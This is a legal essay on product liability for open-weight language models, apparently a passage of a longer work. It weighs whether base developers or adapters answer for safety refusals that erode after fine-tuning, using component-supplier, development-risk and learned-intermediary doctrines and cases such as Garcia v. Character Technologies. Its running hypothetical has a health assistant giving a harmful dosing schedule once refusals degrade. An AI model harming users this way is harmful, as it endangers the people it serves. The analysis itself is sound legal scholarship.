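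The American test of a reasonable alternative design depends less on the market, because the claimant does not have to show that a competitor already sells the alternative. This weakens the developer's argument that its text was ordinary, and the main question becomes whether safety text would have worked. Ordinary products can also need warnings, so the claim about what the model card left out does not require the model to be worse than its competitors.

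What the developer says about its model also matters. A base model is not supposed to refuse anything by itself, and the developer of Trinity-Large-TrueBase warns users of this in the model card. But the developer also recommends the model for fine-tuning there, so an adapter may expect ordinary safety tuning to work on it, though not to survive every later update. Users have expectations about the assistant rather than the base model, so an assistant that refuses 65 out of 100 harmful requests, when its competitors refuse about 95, could be defective even if the base model is not.

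The evidence so far makes it hard to call an ordinary final window a defect. The claimant would have a stronger case if the base model lost far more refusals than its competitors did, if the developer had contaminated it by mistake, or if the developer had advertised durable safety tuning.

### What the adapter could have found

Lu and colleagues' branches scored about the same after fine-tuning, so neither the adapter's first tests nor any other reasonable inspection at that point would have revealed that one branch was more fragile.

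A test after the update would have revealed the loss of refusals at once. Such testing also takes little compute. Lu and colleagues ran their refusal tests on a single graphics processor and limited each answer to 64 tokens. AdvBench contains 520 requests, and XSTest's unsafe set contains 200. Before committing to a base model, an adapter could also fine-tune a copy, apply the sort of update it expects to make later and repeat the tests.

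The adapter would have to choose its tests carefully. In the web branch, the main preference update reduced refusals by 11.7 points on AdvBench but by 51.9 on XSTest's unsafe prompts. An adapter that used only AdvBench would have found a modest loss and might reasonably have released the update.

Even a good test would show only that the health assistant's refusals fell from 95 to 65, not that a different final window would have prevented eight of those losses. To learn that, the adapter would need a second base model identical except for its window, and normally only the base developer could make one. The adapter would also need more than 100 requests. If the true refusal rates are 65 and 73 per cent, a simple comparison needs about 520 separate requests for each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

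Comparing the assistant with other products built on the same model would not isolate the cause either. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly available fine-tunes in the Llama-3.2-1B family with Meta's own tuned version. Average safety scores for seven of them ranged from 14.2 points below Meta's version to 6.2 points above it. Models with a common origin can therefore differ widely in safety, depending on what later developers do. A poor score is a good reason to withhold a model, but it is weak evidence that the base model is at fault.

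In the running example, suppose first that the adapter did not retest refusals, even if it tested helpfulness. The fall to 65 was then undiscovered but not latent, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed it. By 2026 researchers had repeatedly shown that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the supplier of a health assistant would struggle to justify skipping the test. The base model's contribution of eight refusals to the fall would still be latent, but the adapter could have seen that the updated assistant was unsafe without knowing about it.

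If the adapter saw the figure of 65 and released the update anyway, its position would be worse. In *Lambert v Lewis* (1981), a farmer kept using a trailer coupling after he could see that part of it had broken, and the trailer came loose and caused a fatal accident. The coupling's design was defective, but the House of Lords held that the farmer could not recover the compensation he owed the victims from the dealer. The court reasoned that the dealer's warranty did not entitle him to keep using a coupling he knew was damaged. A base developer would make the same argument against an adapter that knew its assistant had stopped refusing.

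An adapter that finds the loss in testing and repairs the model before release has a different complaint, because nobody is hurt and it has lost only time and money. The repair may be inexpensive. Han and Takahashi extracted a small safety patch from Meta's tuned Llama model and applied it to the fine-tunes without further training. Safety scores rose by an average of 8.5 points, although results were more mixed on a second family of models.

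The position changes when the gyms run the last update. The assistant they received still refused 95 of 100 harmful requests, and a chain of gyms has no obvious reason to keep a set of dangerous prompts or to know that training on customer conversations can weaken refusals. Because what counts as a reasonable inspection depends on who is inspecting, the weakness may be latent to the gyms even though the adapter could have found it by running a trial update. If the adapter knew that its customers would train the assistant further, it should have run that trial or given them the tests.

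The gyms' update might also count as a new product in Europe. According to DataGuidance, the new EU product liability directive treats a product as coming onto the market when a software update substantially modifies it. A court would then examine the assistant with the gyms' changes, as well as the version the adapter delivered.

### What an inspection of the weights reveals

An adapter has the whole base model on its own computers, so a developer could argue that nothing about it is hidden. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, showed that the weights do contain readable traces of the training data. His method examines the model's last layer, a large table with one row of numbers for each token. The layer multiplies this table by the model's internal state to give every possible next token a score. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table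 *W* as a product

*W* = *USV*ᵀ

in which *S* ranks a set of directions by strength, *V* describes the internal states that correspond to each direction, and *U* gives every token a score along it. Listing the highest-scoring tokens for each direction shows which words the model tends to favour together. The method takes five lines of code and a few minutes, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

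In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction picked out English words with pre-nineteenth-century spellings, which suggests that Google had trained the model on many digitised old books. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions picked out words that Miyashita considered unfit to print. These directions appeared in both the base model and its tuned version, so tuning had not removed them.

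Such a check could give an adapter a reason to ask about undisclosed data, but it would not show how long refusals will last. A list of words does not show when they appeared in training, and Lu and colleagues found that the same safety text protected refusals much better when it came last. This layer can also stay nearly the same when behaviour changes greatly. It was almost identical in Gemma's base and tuned versions, although tuning had turned one into an assistant.

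Even Lu and colleagues, who had both branches to compare and knew which one was fragile, could not clearly tell them apart by looking inside them. Having a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can find this weakness by inspecting them.

### Infected blood and failing pacemakers

Two European cases concern a risk that experts knew existed in a class of products but could not detect in individual items. In one, 114 people claimed compensation for hepatitis C infections from blood transfusions given from March 1988 onwards. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for most of that period the blood authorities had no way to identify the infected bags. The authorities argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions, not perfectly clean blood.

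The Queen's Bench Division rejected that argument. Burton held that patients were entitled to expect uninfected blood, because nobody had told them of the risk and society had not accepted it. It was irrelevant whether the authorities could have avoided the infection, because investigating what they should have done would have brought back the arguments about carelessness that strict liability was meant to remove. He also rejected the suggestion that the shared risk made every bag equally defective, since about 99 in 100 would have harmed no one.

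Later English judges have been less generous to claimants. Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) describes a High Court judgment that departed from Burton's approach to defects. An artificial hip component had fractured, but the judge found that it was not defective, according to DAC Beachcroft's *The Consumer Protection Act revisited*. In 2018, 312 people who brought a group action over metal-on-metal hips also failed to prove a defect, in a judgment that Global Compliance News called arguably more favourable to defendants. A lawyer who relied on the blood case today would have to address these judgments and *Hastings*.

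In its 2015 *Boston Scientific* ruling, the European Court of Justice went further than Burton in one respect. According to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015), the importer told doctors in 2005 that a seal in its pacemakers might degrade and drain the battery early, and advised them to consider replacing the devices. Health insurers sued for the cost of the operations. Nobody could prove that the removed pacemakers had been faulty because, as Courthouse News reported, they were destroyed without being tested.

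The court held that if devices in one group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat all of them as defective without proof about the individual device. It relied on the patients' particular vulnerability and the abnormal damage that a failure could cause, in reasoning that Sanchez-Graells quotes in *Don't skip a beat*. The importer was liable for the cost of replacing the pacemakers. For some implanted defibrillators, the importer had advised doctors only to turn off a magnetic switch, and the court left national judges to decide whether that was enough to make them safe. Sanchez-Graells criticizes the ruling for paying too little attention to the doctors who choose these devices and decide whether to replace them.

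Both cases help a claimant answer the argument that nobody could have identified the weak model in advance. If experts know that some base models lose refusals unusually fast, a developer should not escape liability just because adapters cannot tell which ones. But the *Boston Scientific* rule is less necessary for models than for pacemakers, because testing one copy of a model shows how all identical copies behave and does not destroy anything. An expert can repeat the adapter's update on the same weights years later, so a court has little reason to presume a defect when it could have the defect measured.

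The idea of a production series also fits poorly once adapters have changed the model. The pacemakers shared the same suspect seal in the same device. A health assistant, a coding tool and a translation service may share a base model, but each has a different adapter, and Han and Takahashi's results suggest that their refusals will not weaken to the same degree. A measured weakness in the base model would be a reason to test all the products built on it, but not proof that all of them are defective.

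The blood case is also an imperfect analogy because an infected bag differed from the blood the authorities meant to supply, while an ordinary final window produces exactly the model the developer intended. The claimant would therefore still need to show why people were entitled to something better. The analogy is closer if the developer contaminated the model by accident.

### Before and after July 2026

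If a claimant proves a defect, the producer still has a defence under the 1985 directive if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the *state-of-the-art* or *development risks* defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was reasonably accessible anywhere, so it is not enough for the producer to show that it and the rest of its industry were unaware of the defect.

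In a 1997 opinion that the Queen's Bench Division quotes, an adviser to the European Court explained accessibility with an imaginary researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery only in a local Chinese journal. A European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of it. But if the discovery is accessible, a single dissenting opinion can be enough to make the risk foreseeable. Lu and colleagues published their paper in English on a public website in July 2026, so a base developer could hardly call it inaccessible.

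For models released before then, the defence depends on how a court describes the defect. The court could describe it broadly, as safety tuning that wears off under harmless updates. Researchers, including Ji and colleagues in their work on elasticity, had published evidence of that risk by 2024. Burton held in the blood case that the defence disappears once people know of the general risk, even if no one can find the defect in a particular bag. On that reasoning, the defence would be unavailable for most recent models. The court could instead describe the defect narrowly, as a final window that made this model's refusals less durable than another window would have. By Lu and colleagues' account, no earlier study had tested whether models that matched after fine-tuning could differ in this way.

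If the claimant describes the weakness broadly, the defence fails, but the weakness then looks like an inherent limitation of all safety tuning and therefore not a defect. If the claimant describes it narrowly, they identify something wrong with this particular model, but a developer who released the model in 2025 has a good argument that nobody could have known about it.

A claimant could answer that the tools for discovering the weakness had existed for years, since Lu and colleagues used a preference-tuning method and refusal tests that were public by 2024. But the blood judgment quotes an academic who thought the defence should cover a drug whose maker had no reason to suspect a particular side effect, and so no reason to test for it. That fits a model from 2025 fairly well, but it fits one from June 2026 less well, because two papers from that spring, both cited by Lu and colleagues,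 gave developers a reason to look for the weakness. *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, from March, reported that small amounts of specialized text in pretraining change the results of later fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, from May, found that data used early in training can affect how well a skill survives further training.

After July 2026 a developer can no longer say that nobody had discovered the effect, only that nobody had discovered it in a fully trained model like its own. Lu and colleagues warn against concluding that late data cannot affect such models. A developer with a large final stage of training therefore has notice of a possible problem. No published work has measured that problem, but the developer could measure it itself. The Court's adviser thought that producers should respond to foreseeable risks with more research or with insurance.

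The relevant date can be uncertain too. If a developer released a model in May and an adapter downloaded it in October, a court would have to decide whether the developer put the model into circulation once or supplied it again with each download. The adapter's product has its own date, so if the adapter launched its assistant in October, it could not rely on what people knew in May.

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists the new EU directive as due to enter national law by 9 December 2026. The directive keeps the defence, but according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, individual countries may remove it, and the relevant knowledge can include what emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. American law generally reaches a similar result without a separate defence, because claims about design and warnings require a foreseeable risk. Manufacturing defect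 claims don't require one, so a developer that contaminated its model by mistake could be liable even if no one understood the consequences.

The European defence is hardest to apply when a base developer ran its own tests, found that refusals wore off quickly and kept the results secret. Burton suggested that unpublished research held inside a company might count as inaccessible, like the Manchurian journal. He did not have to decide the point, and it would be perverse to let the company that holds the research benefit from it. Even if a court allowed that, the secret results would be strong evidence in a negligence claim, because they would show that the developer foresaw the risk.

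## The base model as a component

Even a base developer that admits its model is weak can argue that it did not make the assistant that hurt the user. This argument has support in American law, under which a *component supplier*, a company whose product someone else builds into a finished one, is usually not liable for flaws in the finished product.

Under Section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The second, which can apply even if the component is sound, is that the supplier *substantially participated* in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Courts developed these rules for machine parts and materials, so applying them to an open-weight model means arguing by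 analogy.

### An accident in a microwave oven factory

*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, decided by the Supreme Court of Tennessee in 2001, concerned a line of metal presses at a Sharp factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, and another company, Orii, designed the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when something interrupted the beam. But the layout put a robot in the beam of the last press, so Sharp could run the line only with that curtain switched off. In 1996 McArthur Davis reached between the posts of the disabled curtain to remove scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

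Davis settled with Orii. His claim against Komatsu was harder because his own expert criticized the line, not the press as a separate product. A federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law included a special rule for components. The Tennessee court adopted section 5, noting that every court it had found that had considered the question had accepted such a rule. It did not decide whether Komatsu should win, because the federal court had not asked.

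Their reasons concern fairness and cost. A supplier with no role in designing a machine has not made it dangerous. If suppliers were liable anyway, they would need experts in every customer's line of business to check designs for which the customers are already responsible. The court quoted an earlier judgment, which found that this burden outweighed the benefit of giving claimants "an additional pocket to look to for recovery".

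Knowing the customer's plans does not by itself make a supplier liable. In another case the court discussed, a furnace maker knew that a foundry meant to install its furnace with an open pit around it. A worker fell into the pit, and a jury found for him. The judge overturned the verdict because the foundry had created the pit and nobody claimed that the furnace failed to heat metal properly.

On this reasoning, a base developer has no duty to study every adapter's tuning data and update schedule. If the health assistant became dangerous only because the adapter chose a bad update, the base model is like Komatsu's press. The developer loses this protection if the base model was itself defective, but a claimant would struggle to prove that an ordinary final window is a defect.

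### Sand or poisoned coffee beans

Courts apply the same rule to raw materials. Sand cannot be defectively designed, and a builder who uses it where it doesn't belong is responsible for that choice. But a raw material can be defective if it is contaminated. *Product Liability* (Fischer, 2002) notes that the official commentary on section 402A draws this distinction. A supplier of pig iron is unlikely to be liable if the iron proves unsuitable for a child's tricycle, but a supplier of coffee beans containing arsenic remains liable even though another company roasts them.

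A base model resembles sand in having many uses, and the developer may never hear of most of them. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, reviewed dozens of American cases and found that courts protect the supplier of a properly made material under four conditions:

- The supplier did not design the material for one particular type of product.
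- The material is a standard item that is generally safe as a building block.
- Another company adapted it to make the finished product.
- The danger comes from the specialized end use and not from normal handling of the material.

Mansfield had represented the chemical company DuPont in many of these cases, so he was not a neutral observer. But Fischer, a law professor, also found that most courts do not hold component and raw material suppliers liable for flaws in the finished product.

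An engineered product can count as a raw material, which weakens an objection a claimant might raise, that base models differ from sand because people design them. DuPont's cases concerned Teflon, an industrial plastic that a company called Vitek used to make jaw implants. The implants reportedly broke up inside patients. Vitek petitioned for bankruptcy in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. Courts repeatedly ruled for DuPont, often because Teflon had many safe uses and DuPont had played no part in designing the implants.

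The argument for comparing the base model to the coffee beans is that its weakness is present on delivery and survives processing. Fine-tuning did not remove the difference between Lu and colleagues' branches, just as roasting does not remove arsenic. The buyer also cannot detect the weakness by looking at the product. The danger does not seem to depend on one specialized use, because the web branch lost more refusals than the safety branch in all five of the main comparisons, and refusals matter for almost any public assistant.

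But arsenic doesn't belong in coffee, whereas most language models learn from ordinary web text. People also agree on what clean coffee is, while nobody has set a limit on how much a model's refusals may erode. If a developer contaminated a model by mistake and this weakened later safety tuning, the model would be fairly close to the poisoned beans, but a model the developer deliberately finished on ordinary text is closer to sand.

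For a claimant, the air valve in *Beauchamp v. Russell* (1982), which Fischer discusses, may be a better analogy than either. The valve was used in many kinds of machine. Air pressure left in the lines could still move a machine after someone had switched it off, and a worker clearing a jam in a box stacker was injured when its plates closed on him. The valve maker had not designed the stacker, but there was evidence that one set of warnings and installation instructions would have suited every user. The court let the claim go to a jury, reasoning that the duty to collect and pass on information should fall on whoever has the greatest access to it and can provide it most cheaply.

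Courts have drawn a similar line in vehicle cases. They have usually allowed claims that tyre and rim makers should have warned about explosions from mismatched parts, because any vehicle can have that problem. But they have generally rejected claims that the maker of a multi-purpose truck chassis should have warned about the risks of one particular conversion.

A base model on which refusals wear off unusually fast could resemble the valve, because every adapter building an assistant would want to know about that weakness. The claimant would have to show that the weakness appears in most assistants built on the model. The developer could answer with Han and Takahashi's finding that products built on the same Llama models differ widely in safety.

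### What only the supplier knows

Mansfield's main argument for protecting suppliers is that each manufacturer can investigate its own product more cheaply than a supplier can investigate every use of its material. A supplier can sell both a material and information about it. Consumers can't easily buy safety information separately, so the law makes the manufacturer of a finished product provide both together. Applying this requirement to a multi-purpose material could cost more than the material itself. A valve may be cheap to make, but learning about the dangers it presents in log-splitters, forklifts and rubbish trucks is expensive. A company that makes log-splitters can hire an expert on log-splitters and spread the cost over its sales.

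Suppliers may also leave the market. DuPont kept winning its lawsuits, but Mansfield reports that the cost of the litigation led raw material suppliers to stop selling to the medical device industry.

This argument is persuasive for facts about the adapter's product. It would be expensive for a base developer to investigate what dosing advice its model gives after each adapter has tuned it, while the maker of a health assistant has to investigate that anyway. The argument is much weaker for facts about the base model's training. The developer should already have a record of what went into the final window, and one description would serve every adapter. An adapter can't get this information by hiring an expert, because inspecting the weights does not reliably reveal it.

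Mansfield concedes that the usual reasons for protecting suppliers would arguably fail if a supplier already knew more than its customer about the risk in the finished product. He still opposes a duty to pass on everything the supplier knows, arguing that after an accident a lawyer can often find some report or memorandum that an employee saw and did not send to the customer. This is a fair concern for a base developer with thousands of internal test results, but it matters less if the duty covers only a short list of facts, such as the size and sources of the final window.

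The speed at which refusals erode is a harder case, because the developer must run tests to learn it and the result depends partly on the adapter's tuning. But a developer could apply one standard round of safety tuning and one standard update to each base model, measure how fast refusals erode, and give every adapter the result. Each adapter would still test its own product. Fischer supports dividing responsibility this way when one company can detect a danger more cheaply and another can prevent it more cheaply.

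Dividing the work can also waste money. In an example Fischer takes from Richard Cunningham, it costs one company $23 to detect a danger and warn of it, and another $25 to remove it, while the expected liability is $35. If each company faces the full $35, both will take precautions, and together they will spend $48 to prevent a $35 loss. One standard test would probably be worth its cost for a base model that thousands of adapters use, but it might not be for a small laboratory's experimental model.

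Case law is less favourable to adapters than this reasoning suggests. In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment Co.* (1993), a woman caught her gloved hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning pig intestines. The chain's supplier also made such machines and had redesigned its own to remove the hazard, yet a federal appeal court ruled in the supplier's favour. However, the machine's maker could see that the chain had no guard, while an adapter can't see what was in the final window of a base model's training.

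Mansfield also cites a 1992 decision in which a federal court in North Dakota suggested that a supplier might be liable for concealing its conclusive knowledge that a material was unsuitable for the customer's product. This resembles the version of the running example in which the base developer tested its model, saw poor results and kept silent. But a small experiment might not count as conclusive, and a developer that has never heard of the adapter can't know what the adapter is building.

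### The claim against Google

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the closest case so far to a decision about a language model as a component. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the court allowed most of her claims to continue. At that stage it had to assume her factual allegations were true, so it decided only whether they could make the defendants liable if she proved them.

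Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google declined to release publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. Google argued that the complaint identified neither a proprietary Google part in Character.AI nor substantial participation by Google in integrating one. The court found Garcia's allegations enough to allege that Google supplied a component.

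Garcia also alleged that Google had supplied cloud services and specialized processors without which Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". The court held that this considerable involvement supported her theory of substantial participation. She alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which she said led her son to read too much into its replies. The court applied the test in section 5, citing a Florida appeal decision that had relied on it.

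The court also said, more importantly for a base developer, that Garcia had not alleged that Google supplied a component if she meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. It compared this to an earlier case about drug labels, in which a judge rejected the idea that brand-name companies supplied a component to generic manufacturers who chose to use an identical label.

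The passage gives good protection to a company whose research paper a competitor followed, but much less to an open-weight developer whose weights an adapter downloaded. The competitor trains its own model using the published method, whereas the adapter builds a product from the developer's weights. The developer would therefore stretch the passage too far by arguing that it, too, merely made technology public.

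The court's reasoning on participation is also open to question. Supplying computing power looks more like providing a service than helping to design an app. The court itself cited a case in which a company designed car seats with a carmaker but did not substantially participate in integrating them into the cars. If joint work on the seats was not enough, it is odd that cloud computing counted for so much. However, the alleged relationship was unusually close, and the court noted elsewhere in the order that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

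A separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing also survived. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. A base developer may know that its model loses refusals quickly without knowing that a particular adapter is selling an unsafe assistant. The claim also requires substantial assistance, and routine business services don't count.

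The court treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. This could be a problem for the user in the running example, because a dosing schedule is information. The user's lawyer would do better to describe the lost refusals as a defect in the assistant's design. Garcia similarly complained about missing age checks and having no way to exclude indecent content, as well as about what the characters said.

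Her case never reached a verdict. In January 2026 the parties agreed in principle to a settlement that also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The order therefore remains a trial court's decision about allegations, and other courts do not have to follow it.

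Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 while it looked for a buyer, CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Mansfield lists a manufacturer's insolvency among the usual reasons for suing a component supplier, and such suits followed Vitek's collapse. Someone injured by an assistant from a small adapter could likewise have good reason to sue a wealthier base developer.

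In July 2026, a court also ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements made by AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling did not concern a component supplier, though.

### From a download to joint engineering

The Tennessee judges also adopted *comment e*, the official commentary on substantial participation. A supplier may substantially participate if the manufacturer invites it to design a component specifically for the product, or to help change the product so that the component fits. It may also do so by playing a substantial role in deciding which component best suits the product. Building a component to the buyer's specifications, or giving technical services or advice about it, is not enough by itself.

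A base developer that only offers its model for download does none of this. It would be liable only if the model itself were defective. The Supreme Court of Tennessee cited an earlier case in which bleachers collapsed under a spectator. The lumber supplier was not strictly liable, because it did not know what the buyer was building and had not recommended the inferior grade of wood. Recommending a base model for fine-tuning in general, as the card for Trinity-Large-TrueBase does, isn't much like recommending a grade of wood for a particular set of bleachers. Recommending it specifically for health assistants would be closer.

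Publishing a tuning recipe should not by itself change the result, because a guide with suggested data and learning rates is technical advice about the component that the developer offers to everyone. But if the developer recommended a high learning rate without mentioning that a lower one preserves more refusals, a claimant could argue that the instructions were defective, even though the developer had no part in designing the adapter's assistant.

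Paid support could count as participating in the design, depending on what the developer does. Helping an adapter load the model onto its processors is a technical service, but choosing a base model after hearing what the assistant must do is closer to participation. In *Buonanno v. Colmar Belting Co.* (1999), a contractor told Colmar the length, width, speed and motor type it wanted for a conveyor, and Colmar selected and supplied the parts. A worker later caught his arm in an unguarded part of the conveyor. Rhode Island's highest court held that the maker of one of the pulleys had not substantially participated in the design, but that a jury could find Colmar had.

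Fischer criticizes that decision. Colmar claimed that only the contractor could make a guard that fitted, and Fischer argues that if that was true, Colmar should not be liable for failing to provide one. He prefers the approach of *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), which concerned a garbage truck with no reversing alarm that another company had built on a Ford chassis. The court exonerated Ford after asking who normally installed such alarms, who had the relevant expertise, and at what stage installation was most practical.

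In the running example, these questions would have different answers for different precautions. Only the base developer can practically change or describe its final window. The adapter knows more about health and fitness assistants, and it is the company that can test each update before release. Even a base developer that gave a lot of paid support could fairly say it was not responsible for the adapter's decision to skip those tests.

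That answer is less convincing if the developer helped with the tests. Mansfield cites a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court held DuPont liable after it had advised a customer on the formula for a compound and run quality control tests on it. A base developer that recommends a mix of tuning data to the adapter and checks the tuned model's refusal rates would be in a similar position.

The two companies might engineer the health assistant jointly, choosing a final window and designing the safety tuning together. The developer would then probably be a substantial participant, unless it had simply followed the adapter's specifications. If it were, the user's case would be easier, because the user would no longer have to prove that the base model was defective. The user could argue that the joint design produced a defective assistant, even if the experts disagreed about whether eight of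 the lost refusals came from the final window.

If the companies worked together only on the first release, the developer could still point out that the assistant refused 95 of 100 harmful requests at that point and that the adapter's later update caused the problem. The user would have a stronger reply if the joint design had included regular updates.

The name companies give their relationship doesn't establish whether the base model's developer helped design the downstream product. For example, Moonshot's "authorized commercial partnership" with Cursor doesn't show that Moonshot helped design the coding tool.

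### Whether tuning is a substantial change

Even if the base model was defective, its developer may rely on the requirement in section 402A that a product reach the user "without substantial change". Fine-tuning can alter every weight while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact, so counting the changed weights would not show whether the change was substantial. Fischer argues that the phrase "substantial change" is more useful for stating a conclusion than for reaching one.

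*Strict products liability; component part*, a New Mexico jury instruction on NMOneSource, gives a more precise rule. A component supplier can be liable if its component is in the finished product substantially unchanged, or in a condition in which the supplier could reasonably have expected it to be used. A substantial change relieves the supplier of liability only if the change was a cause of the harm.

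The adapter's original safety tuning changed the model's behaviour greatly, but it taught the assistant to refuse the request for a dosing schedule. This made the injury less likely, so the tuning should not relieve the base developer of responsibility. The assistant stopped refusing only after the later preference update, so the base developer could argue that this update was a substantial change and a cause of the harm.

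The claimant could reply that adapters routinely update their models, so the model was still in a condition the developer should have expected. A developer that recommends its model for fine-tuning would find that hard to deny. The Tennessee statute at issue in *Davis* supports a similar reply, because it protects the maker of a safe product from the effects of later alterations only if those alterations were unforeseeable.

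The developer would have a much better defence if the adapter had continued pretraining, as Cursor did, because text added later can undo the protection from a final window. If experts found that this extra pretraining had made the refusals fragile, it would be a cause of the harm. The developer might have expected someone to continue pretraining its model, but the weakness would have come from the adapter's data.

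## When a supplier may rely on the adapter to know and to warn

The component rule does not excuse a base developer from warning about dangers in the base model itself. In the running example, the model card contains nothing about refusals wearing off. If the injured user sues over that omission, the developer will probably reply that the adapter was an expert company that knew or should have known of the danger, and that warning users was the adapter's job.

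Two American rules let a supplier leave warnings to someone else. The *learned intermediary* rule lets the maker of a prescription drug warn the doctor instead of the patient. The *sophisticated intermediary* rule sometimes lets a supplier rely on an informed business buyer to warn people further down the chain. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court called the terminology "notoriously confusing" and noted that courts in Florida and Texas have used the name "learned intermediary" for the commercial rule. A developer would gain from the confusion, because the medical rule protects suppliers far better.

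### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

West Virginia's highest court traced the history of the medical rule in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007). A New York trial court first applied the rule in 1948, after a 13-month-old child died from receiving more than the recommended dose of a prescription suppository. The family claimed that the maker had given too little information. The judge dismissed the claim because he saw no reason to believe a doctor would set aside his own knowledge of the drug in favour of the maker's, or rely on the maker's information without reading it. A federal appeals court first used the phrase "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966).

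Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) contains the modern version. A prescription drug or medical device is defective if its maker fails to give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce those risks. The maker must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position.

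The rule assumes that the doctor knows the patient, has a professional duty to learn about the drug, and weighs its risks against that patient's needs. Doctors must also tell patients about the important risks of a treatment, so the warning should reach patients in a form they can understand. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), a unanimous decision of the California Supreme Court, Justice Groban explained that a patient who received the technical details directly from the maker might refuse a treatment that would save their life.

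A maker that adequately warns the doctor has therefore met its duty to warn, even if the doctor never tells the patient. The patient can then sue the doctor but not the maker. If the maker fails to warn the doctor, the patient can sue the maker for that, though the maker has no separate duty to warn the patient.

Courts have made exceptions for vaccines, contraceptive pills and devices, drugs that makers advertise to the public or promote too heavily, and drugs withdrawn from the market. Some of these exceptions fit the reasoning behind the rule. At a mass vaccination, for example, there may be no doctor who considers each person's case. The West Virginia court refused to adopt the rule because it thought there were too many exceptions. It also doubted that doctors still played the role the rule depends on, citing a 1997 survey in which only a third of 1,000 patients said their doctors had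 told them about dangerous side effects. Justice Starcher, who agreed with the result, objected that the rule shifts liability from a careless maker to an innocent doctor.

His side has since lost the argument, and the basic rule is settled law for prescription drugs. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey for defence lawyers, quotes a 2022 decision in which Washington's highest court counted every state as having adopted the rule in some form.

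### Whether a better warning would have mattered

A claimant must prove both that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have prevented the injury. The second is difficult to prove when the warning would have gone to someone other than the claimant.

Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help her. Her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times with a device from Somatics. She alleged that the treatment had caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics had not warned her doctor of this risk. The doctor said he would have recommended the treatment even if he had been warned of the risk. A federal trial judge ruled that this defeated her claim, and the appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether state law required that result.

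Groban held that Himes could succeed by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's advice. Her own testimony that she would have refused would not settle the matter, because an injured patient may sincerely believe that in hindsight. He accepted that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor thought necessary to save their life. The court did not decide whether Himes's case was one of those rare cases.

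On a blog for defence lawyers, Boranian (2024) complained that the decision lowers the claimant's burden and will lead to "outright speculation". But courts had already been lenient on this point in other cases. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a "heeding presumption", which lets a claimant reach the jury with fairly weak evidence that anyone would have followed an adequate warning. He expects such doctrines to matter in cases about AI models, where evidence of causation will often be unclear.

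Applied by analogy to the health assistant, *Himes* would give the user two ways to prove their case. They could show that a better warning would have led the adapter to act differently, by choosing another base model or by testing refusals after the update. Or they could show that the adapter would have passed the warning on and that a prudent user would then have avoided the assistant. The first argument is better, because the user wanted the dosing schedule and a notice that the assistant might refuse less often would hardly have put them off.

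The best evidence of whether a better warning would have changed the adapter's choice of base model would be its records from before the accident. If they show that it compared models without considering refusals, as Cursor apparently did when it chose one for its coding tool, a jury may doubt that another line on the model card would have mattered. The adapter's own testimony would be less reliable, because a company facing the same lawsuit has an incentive to say that it would have heeded a better warning. A court might instead ask what a prudent adapter would have done, but Groban adopted such a test only for drugs and medical devices. He also left open what happens when a doctor would never have read the warning, a real possibility with model cards.

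### The asbestos broker and the expert manufacturer

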